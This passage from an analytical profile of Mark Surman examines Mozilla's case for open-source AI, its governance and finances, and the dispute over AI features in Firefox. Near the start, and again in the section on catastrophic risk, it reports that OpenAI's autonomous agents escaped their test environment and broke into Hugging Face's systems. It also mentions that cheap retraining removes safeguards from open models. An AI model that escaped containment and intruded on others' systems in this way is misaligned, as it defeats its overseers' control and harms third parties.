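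The third step is strongest where Surman applied it to governments, because no foreign government can switch off a model that a hospital or ministry has already downloaded. In a related example from July 2026, OpenAI's autonomous agents left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. According to Columbia IGP, an ally of Surman's in this debate, Hugging Face could not deal with the intrusion using closed American models, and turned to a Chinese open-weight model, whose trained parameters can be downloaded, to analyse and contain it. The case supports having a choice of suppliers more than it supports inspection, because Hugging Face needed a model it could use, whether or not anyone had inspected it.

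Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reported that in August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights. Chinese companies had built seven of the eight. In *Fortune*, Surman cited the growth of open models on OpenRouter as a sign of momentum, but he also wanted an alternative to China's laboratories, which most of that growth does not provide. Money is another obstacle. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, estimated that open models do about a third of the world's AI work but collect about 4% of the revenue. A country that wants its own open model may have to pay for it from public funds.

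### Models that no one can recall

A company can cut off a customer who misuses a closed model, but it cannot take back weights it has published, and anyone who has them can train the safeguards away. Basdevant and colleagues, who are on Surman's side of the debate, acknowledged researchers' finding that very cheap extra training can break a released model's safeguards, and listed the problem among the questions still open.

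In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that use AI. Attackers were combining automated hacking tools with cheap open models, or with access to closed models bought from illegal resellers. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) also quoted Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike, who said the safeguards of older open models such as DeepSeek's were easy to overcome. In one attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker gave an AI system only rudimentary instructions, and it found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes.

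In its warning, the NCSC said that the weaknesses were all old and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. It added that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were gaining speed, persistence and lower costs. That is real harm from open models, though much less than the worst that critics fear.

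In July 2026, Krikorian (2026) answered the objection for Mozilla in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, arguing that a company's power to cut off users comes from its contract with its customers, and that the people critics worry about were never customers. Two million open models were already on Hugging Face, and many leading developers were outside the US government's reach.

This is a good argument that an American ban would not remove open models from the world. It is less convincing about the value of control. The NCSC found attackers using resold access to closed models, and a company can at least look for that access and end it. The number of existing models also doesn't settle whether someone should publish the next one. Mozilla estimated that open models match closed ones on long tasks after about four and a half months. If a closed model gains a dangerous ability, everyone,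 including its developer, may have only that long to prepare before people can download a model that has it too.

### Models that are only partly open

The other objection is that most "open" models do not give inspectors the information that Surman's argument depends on. For its September 2026 edition, Mozilla compared 16 notable open releases with the definition of open-source AI from the Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open-source software. None supplied the description of training data that the definition requires.

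The requirement is already a compromise, because the OSI decided, with Mozilla's support, not to demand the full training data, which developers may find hard to share. A developer can meet the definition by describing the data in enough detail, yet all 16 fell short. A Swiss public consortium has released a fully open model, with its weights, data and training code, but such models are not the ones that made open AI popular. Mozilla counts any model with downloadable weights as open in most of its figures, so its evidence of open AI's success comes largely from models that fail the definition.

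Inspectors can still use weights to test a model for bias or security flaws. But without an account of the data, it is hard to trace a fault to its cause or learn whose work the developer used. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* likewise argues that weights alone do not let people properly study or modify a system.

Widder, Whittaker and Myers West argued in *Why open AI systems are actually closed and why this matters* that loose claims about openness often distract from how concentrated the industry is. In July 2026 Mozilla joined Microsoft and Palantir in signing a letter against over-restricting open models. Large companies can sincerely support openness and still profit from it, because they own much of the computing power that others use to run the models.

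### Openness by degrees

Surman and his co-authors turned the 2024 paper into an article for *Communications of the ACM*, a computing journal, which appeared in 2026. *Unpacking Open Source Artificial Intelligence*, by François and colleagues, sets out a framework that grew out of the Columbia Convening of February 2024, where Mozilla and Columbia brought together more than 40 researchers, developers and campaigners to decide what "open" should mean for AI. A second convening that November was about safety. The framework separates a model into data, code and weights, and adds the rest of the system: the hardware it runs on, interface, documentation, licences and safeguards. A developer can open each part to a different degree.

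In Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI*, Surman argued that a system can have open weights and closed training data, and that people should describe this mix precisely instead of calling the whole system open. He added that a model's risk depends on everything around it, including moderation and the setting in which people use it. In Krikorian's example, the same model can run a nurse's advice line or a telephone scam.

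The first idea addresses much of the complaint about partial openness. A regulator who knows which parts are missing can ask for them, and a buyer can avoid paying for openness that is not there. But the framework deliberately sets no minimum, so a company can release weights, keep withholding its data, and lose only a favorable label. Surman's safety argument needs a minimum because inspection requires particular parts.

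The second idea works well for a hospital or a bank, which wants a safe system and will add safeguards. It does not help with an attacker, who chooses every part of the system. In some of the attacks the NCSC described, the system was an open model inside automated hacking software, and no outside company could cut off access to it. Looking at the whole system explains why the same weights are harmless in one place and dangerous in another, but it also means that a developer who publishes the weights gives up control over whether they are used safely.

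### Catastrophic risk

In November 2023, Surman discussed catastrophic risk mainly as a reason other people gave for restricting open models. In *A Third Way on AI*, Surman and François described AI's longer-term risks as still emerging and "more speculative" than present ones such as discrimination. They warned that some people were using the fear of existential risk to propose measures that would shut down open-source AI. They did not say a catastrophe was impossible, or estimate how likely one was. The Joint Statement rejects the view that proprietary control is the only protection against "society-scale harm", but leaves open whether some models should stay closed.

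Whether Surman is right depends on which danger is greater. Keeping models closed increases the danger that a few companies or governments will control AI. But a single release of a sufficiently capable model could let a small group do enormous damage, and no later scrutiny would undo it. Surman writes almost entirely about the first danger. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 makes loss of control harder to treat as speculation, but it happened at a company with closed models, so it does not support keeping models closed either.

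In 2023 he and François asked for "responsible release" instead of a ban, but they did not name an ability that would make a model too dangerous to publish. Basdevant and colleagues discussed one method, staged release, in which auditors and expert testers get a model before the public does. They could then find a dangerous ability while the developer can still keep the weights private. This protects people only if the developer is willing to cancel the release.

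## President since 2022: new organisations and the dispute over Mozilla's direction

While Surman argued publicly for open-source AI, he also gained a say in how all of Mozilla spends its money. He ran only the charity for his first twelve years, then joined the Foundation's board in 2021. Baker wrote in Mozilla's announcement that he was "high on that list" when she considered who should have control of Mozilla. She added that he was joining as an individual, because the executive director had no automatic right to a seat.

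Surman became president in 2022 while remaining executive director. Nabiha Syed succeeded him as executive director in May 2024, and he turned to coordinating Mozilla's organisations. In February 2025 Mozilla set up a leadership council of the organisations' top executives, with Surman as chair. The council meets monthly and decides on major projects and how to divide resources. Baker, a co-founder of Mozilla, left the boards of the Foundation and the Corporation when the council was set up. Surman presented her departure as part of a renewal that had begun in 2022 and gave no other reason. Baker had once wanted to keep product questions away from the Foundation's director, but Surman now chaired a council that included the head of the Firefox company.

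Some accounts, such as eWeek's *Mozilla’s $1.4B AI Rebel Alliance Strategy* from early 2026, still call Surman president of the Mozilla Foundation, but that title is probably out of date. Mozilla's leadership page lists him as president of Mozilla.org and a member of the Foundation's and the Corporation's boards. The central team he leads left the Foundation when Mozilla.org became fully operational in June 2026, and Syed runs the Foundation.

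### Mozilla Ventures and Mozilla.ai

Mozilla Ventures, which began in late 2022, buys shares in young technology companies. It started with $35 million and was seeking more capital in January 2026, according to Storyboard18's *Mozilla’s Mark Surman seeks rebel alliance to counter Big AI dominance* (2026). By then the fund was assessing each investment against the Mozilla Manifesto and had developed side letters, short agreements with founders that supplement the investment contract.

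The fund had invested in 45 companies by late 2024 and later passed 55, according to GMI Post's *Mozilla bets on an open-source counterweight in the global AI race*. The best known is Hugging Face. Another is Flower, which makes software for training a model on data held in many places without first gathering it in one. If the original $35 million paid for all 55 investments, the average was about $640,000, which buys little influence over a sizeable company. Mozilla expects each fund to run for 10 to 12 years, so the first cannot show its full return before 2032, and until then the number of investments only measures how active it has been.

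Mozilla.ai, the company Surman announced in 2023, makes tools for developers who want to use open-source AI. Its progress was slow at first. In *Evolving Together*, Surman (2024) wrote that Mozilla did not yet have "a real product" or a meaningful enough foothold in AI, and had no clear economic model for the new era. The following June, Mozilla's strategy still listed becoming a player in open-source AI as a goal.

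By November 2025 Mozilla could point to the company's Choice First Stack, a set of tools for building and testing AI agents, and to llamafile, which lets people run a model on their own computer. For 2026 Mozilla planned a hosted platform where developers could run agents built on open-source AI.

Mozilla gives no separate revenue figure for Mozilla.ai, but its strategy implies a rough upper limit. In 2025 only one Mozilla organisation earned more than $25 million a year from outside sources other than royalties. That was almost certainly the Mozilla Corporation, which sells subscriptions and advertising, so Mozilla.ai was earning less than $25 million a year from such sources two years after its launch.

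### How Mozilla.org works

Mozilla needed a way to divide money among its foundation, several companies and venture fund. In Mozilla's *The web is evolving. So are we*, Surman described Mozilla.org as a "strategic endowment". Like an ordinary endowment, it invests its money and pays out part of the return, but it also owns Mozilla's companies and trademarks, sets the long-term strategy and allocates money to each organisation based on an annual plan. It pays the Foundation a yearly operating grant.

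The Foundation depends on Mozilla.org for its budget but has formal control over it. According to Mozilla, the Foundation appoints most of Mozilla.org's board and includes Mozilla.org's finances in its own accounts. Morrison Foerster, the law firm that advised on the change, confirms that Mozilla.org has charitable status.

Surman is not one of the nine members of Mozilla.org's board, but he sits on the Foundation board, which appoints most of them. The nine include Helen King-Turvey, who as Helen King had backed his fellowship at the Shuttleworth Foundation, and the people who became chairs of the Foundation and the Corporation in 2025. None of this is improper, and charities often share directors with the bodies they own. But Mozilla has no outside shareholders who could vote against a strategy, so its overlapping boards are the main check on him.

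### The 2026–2028 strategy

Surman said in *How Mozilla is adapting to the AI age* (Axios, 2025) that Mozilla wanted to do for AI what it had done for the web. Mozilla (2025) drafted its plan for this in June and published it in November. The plan has three parts: open-source tools for developers, consumer products with AI that people can trust, and public-interest technology that the market would not build. Mozilla had always pursued both mission and money, and the plan set targets for this "double bottom line".

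| Target for 2026–2028 | Starting point |
|---|---|
| Every operating organisation has a flagship AI product that advances the Manifesto | 40% of them |
| Income from outside search grows 20% a year | About $90 million in 2025 |
| At least three organisations each earn over $25 million a year from outside, excluding royalties | One |
| Royalties and dividends paid to Mozilla.org grow 10% a year | $24 million in 2025 |

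The income target is ambitious, but meeting it would still leave Mozilla dependent on search. Three years of 20% growth would raise $90 million to about $156 million. If royalties stayed near their 2023 level of $495 million, search would bring in roughly three-quarters of the total, compared with about 85% in 2025.

The leading mission target has a different problem, because it counts AI products. If the Thunderbird team made email more private without using AI, the work would not count towards it. By January 2026 Mozilla had reworded the target so that every product should offer "genuine choice", meaning useful, trustworthy AI or no AI at all. The change followed weeks of public complaints about AI in Firefox, although Mozilla did not say the complaints had caused it.

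Mozilla listed among its weaknesses slowness and a "mixed track record" of turning ideas into results. It plans to build on open models that others make, and it warned that its strategy could become obsolete if large American companies and Chinese developers stopped releasing such models and no public ones replaced them.

### The "rebel alliance" plan

Surman gave the strategy a new name on 27 January 2026, when he told CNBC that Mozilla was assembling "a rebel alliance of sorts" of start-ups, developers and technologists working in the public interest, according to PYMNTS's *Mozilla Recruits Partners to Take on AI Goliaths*. "It's super corny, but people totally get it," he said.

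Mozilla expected to spend about $650 million in total in 2026, with about 80% going to core products such as Firefox and Thunderbird. The remaining 20%, or about $130 million, was for trustworthy and open-source AI, including features in Mozilla's own products and grants and investments in other organisations. Slashdot's *Mozilla is Building an AI 'Rebel Alliance'*, summarising the CNBC report, described Mozilla as deploying roughly $1.4 billion in reserves to fund the alliance, which is much more than the actual budget.

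OpenAI had by then raised more than $60 billion and Anthropic more than $30 billion. Mozilla's reserves are less than 2% of that total, so it cannot compete by training models on the same scale. Surman's plan depends on many small organisations jointly doing work that none of them could afford alone.

### Whether Firefox can pay for Mozilla

Surman's first argument for expanding beyond Firefox is financial. In February 2025 he wrote that to survive, Mozilla had to strengthen Firefox, find new income and pursue its mission in new ways, all at once. The strategy described search as "collapsing" as people turned to generative AI. If advertisers spend less on search, Google will have less reason to pay for a place in Firefox. Changing search partners would not solve that problem. Mozilla replaced Google with Yahoo as Firefox's default search engine in the United States in 2014, then returned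 to Google three years later.

The Mozilla Foundation's audited accounts confirm the dependence, but they show a slow decline rather than a collapse. Royalties, which come mainly from search deals, fell from $527.6 million in 2021 to $510.4 million in 2022 and $494.9 million in 2023. Slightly more than half of that 6% drop came in 2022, before ChatGPT could have had much effect. For 2024 Mozilla reported $658.5 million in "Firefox related income". That category is broader, so the figure doesn't show whether royalties recovered, but it makes a collapse that year unlikely.

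Mozilla's other sources of income had not made up the difference. Subscription and advertising revenue fell by 14% in 2023, to $64.8 million, according to the Mozilla Foundation's accounts for the following year. Donations are smaller still, and Surman expected more than 400,000 people to give the Foundation and Thunderbird just over $14 million in 2024. He was also exploring advertising that protects privacy, and in June 2024 Mozilla bought Anonym, an advertising technology company. Jamie Zawinski, one of Mozilla's founders, complained that month that Mozilla was now an advertising company. Surman acknowledged the tension between Mozilla's habit of collecting as little data as possible and its need to use data in new products.

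Meanwhile, Mozilla's total assets grew from $966 million at the end of 2020 to $1.48 billion at the end of 2023, according to Mozilla Foundation accounts. Critics can reasonably ask why Mozilla did not spend more of this money on Firefox. Surman can answer that if the search payments stopped, $1.4 billion would cover only a little over two years of spending at the 2026 rate. That would give Mozilla time to find another source of income, which the new ventures have yet to provide.

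A version of Firefox for organisations might satisfy both sides. Mozilla's *Découvrez Firefox Enterprise* introduced it in October 2026 and aimed it at institutions that were reconsidering who controls the technology they depend on. If they pay for it, Firefox itself will earn money that does not come from search.

### Whether Firefox still gives Mozilla influence

Surman also argues that a browser no longer gives Mozilla enough power over how the internet develops. Mozilla's figures for Firefox's users are hard to reconcile. The June 2025 strategy gives 145 million a month, while the January 2026 report gives about 200 million. Firefox is unlikely to have grown by more than a third in half a year, so Mozilla was probably counting different things. The January report also describes Thunderbird's 20 million users as monthly on one page and daily on another.

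Either figure supports Surman. He says 6 billion people are online, which would mean that between 2% and 3% of them use Firefox. In 2008, Firefox had 170 million users on a much smaller internet.

Mozilla has given two different accounts of how it changed the web. In November 2025 Surman wrote that Firefox had cut Internet Explorer's share of the browser market from 95% to 55% in a few years, which helped to spread open standards. If so, Mozilla's influence came from a popular product, and the critics are right to want a better Firefox. But in January 2026 Mozilla wrote that it had succeeded by building an ecosystem, not by becoming a significant player in the browser market. This second account fits a plan to fund many small allies, but it is hard to reconcile with the first. Web developers had a practical reason to follow open standards once millions of their visitors were using Firefox.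 The alliance has no AI product popular enough to give developers a similar reason.

### AI inside Firefox

Many critics cared more about what Mozilla was adding to its browser than about its investments. In autumn 2025 the blogger Rodrigo Ghedin wrote that he thought nobody wanted AI in Firefox. Taggart, another technology blogger, argued that Mozilla's main objective was its own survival and that Firefox was "not a real priority".

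In December Anthony Enzor-DeMeo, the new chief executive of the Mozilla Corporation, announced that Firefox would become a "modern AI browser". The plans included an AI Window in which users could choose between language models. Alex Kontos, who has spent nearly 15 years building Waterfox, a browser based on Firefox, promised that Waterfox would include no language models, according to heise's *Waterfox positions itself as an AI-free Firefox alternative*. Kontos (2025), in *No AI* Here*, accepted that AI browsers were a real threat to Mozilla and said he sympathised. He gains if unhappy Firefox users switch to Waterfox, but he also needs Mozilla to survive because Waterfox depends on its work.

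The budget is evidence against part of Taggart's charge. Mozilla called growing Firefox its "biggest priority" and planned to spend about $520 million on core products in 2026, four times the amount for AI. In November 2026 Surman was still promoting Firefox's record on privacy, in Sound*Bytes' *PRIVACY STILL MATTERS!* (2026). But the budget doesn't show how well Mozilla uses the money. Mozilla conceded in its own strategy that people widely viewed Firefox and Thunderbird as outdated. If $520 million a year does not change that, another $130 million might not either, and neither Surman nor his critics have shown what the extra money would achieve.

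Whether users want AI is harder to settle. Dash (2025) replied to Ghedin that using AI tools is now a mainstream experience, and that people are less safe when they do it in ordinary browsers. He compared this with when millions of people used Internet Explorer, which was badly insecure, because it came with their computers. Dash also accepted that fashion among technology executives had probably influenced Mozilla. His comparison gives Mozilla a good reason to offer a safer way of using AI, but it does not show that Firefox's users want one, since many of them chose Firefox because it differed from what most people use.

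Mozilla responded by making AI optional. Surman promised that Firefox would not force anyone to use it, and the plan for 2026 included a control that turns off every current and future AI feature. This meets the objection of people who do not want to use AI, but those who think Mozilla should not spend its time on AI features have less reason to be satisfied, because its programmers still have to build them.

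### The cut in advocacy

The complaint about the Foundation is different because it concerns work that Surman had built up. In November 2024 the Foundation cut about 30% of its staff. Syed, the executive director, told employees by email that the advocacy and global programmes divisions were "no longer part of our structure", according to Darmody's *Mozilla Foundation lays off 30pc of staff in division restructure* (2024). Surman was president and sat on the board, but neither Darmody nor Engadget's *Mozilla Foundation cuts 30 percent of its staff* (2024) mentions him, so his part in the decision is unclear.

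SiliconANGLE's *Mozilla’s open internet advocacy efforts falter* (2024) described the layoffs as shutting down the Foundation's advocacy programmes entirely. Brandon Borrman, Mozilla's vice president of communications, denied this, saying that advocacy remained "a central tenet" of the Foundation's work and that the Foundation was reconsidering how to do it. He said the cuts were meant to increase "agility and impact". An immediate shortage of money is unlikely to have been the reason, since Mozilla's net assets had grown by $138 million the year before.

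Later events support Borrman in part. In December 2025 the Mozilla Foundation (2025) and AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated systems, reported that they had asked social media platforms for their 1,000 most-viewed posts. Every platform refused, and the Foundation began a petition asking YouTube, Meta, TikTok, LinkedIn and X to release the information. This was the same kind of campaign as the YouTube study, so the Foundation had not given up advocacy altogether.

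But the critics were right that the Foundation's direction had changed. The 2025 strategy said that too much of the Foundation's work had concentrated on the "downsides and risks" of technology and that it should move resources towards building AI for the public. It treated the Foundation's reputation for advocacy as an obstacle to becoming a steward of public AI data and models. Surman had spent years teaching the Foundation to put pressure on companies. Building alternatives does not replace that pressure, since a public data set gives developers another choice but does not make YouTube disclose what it recommends.
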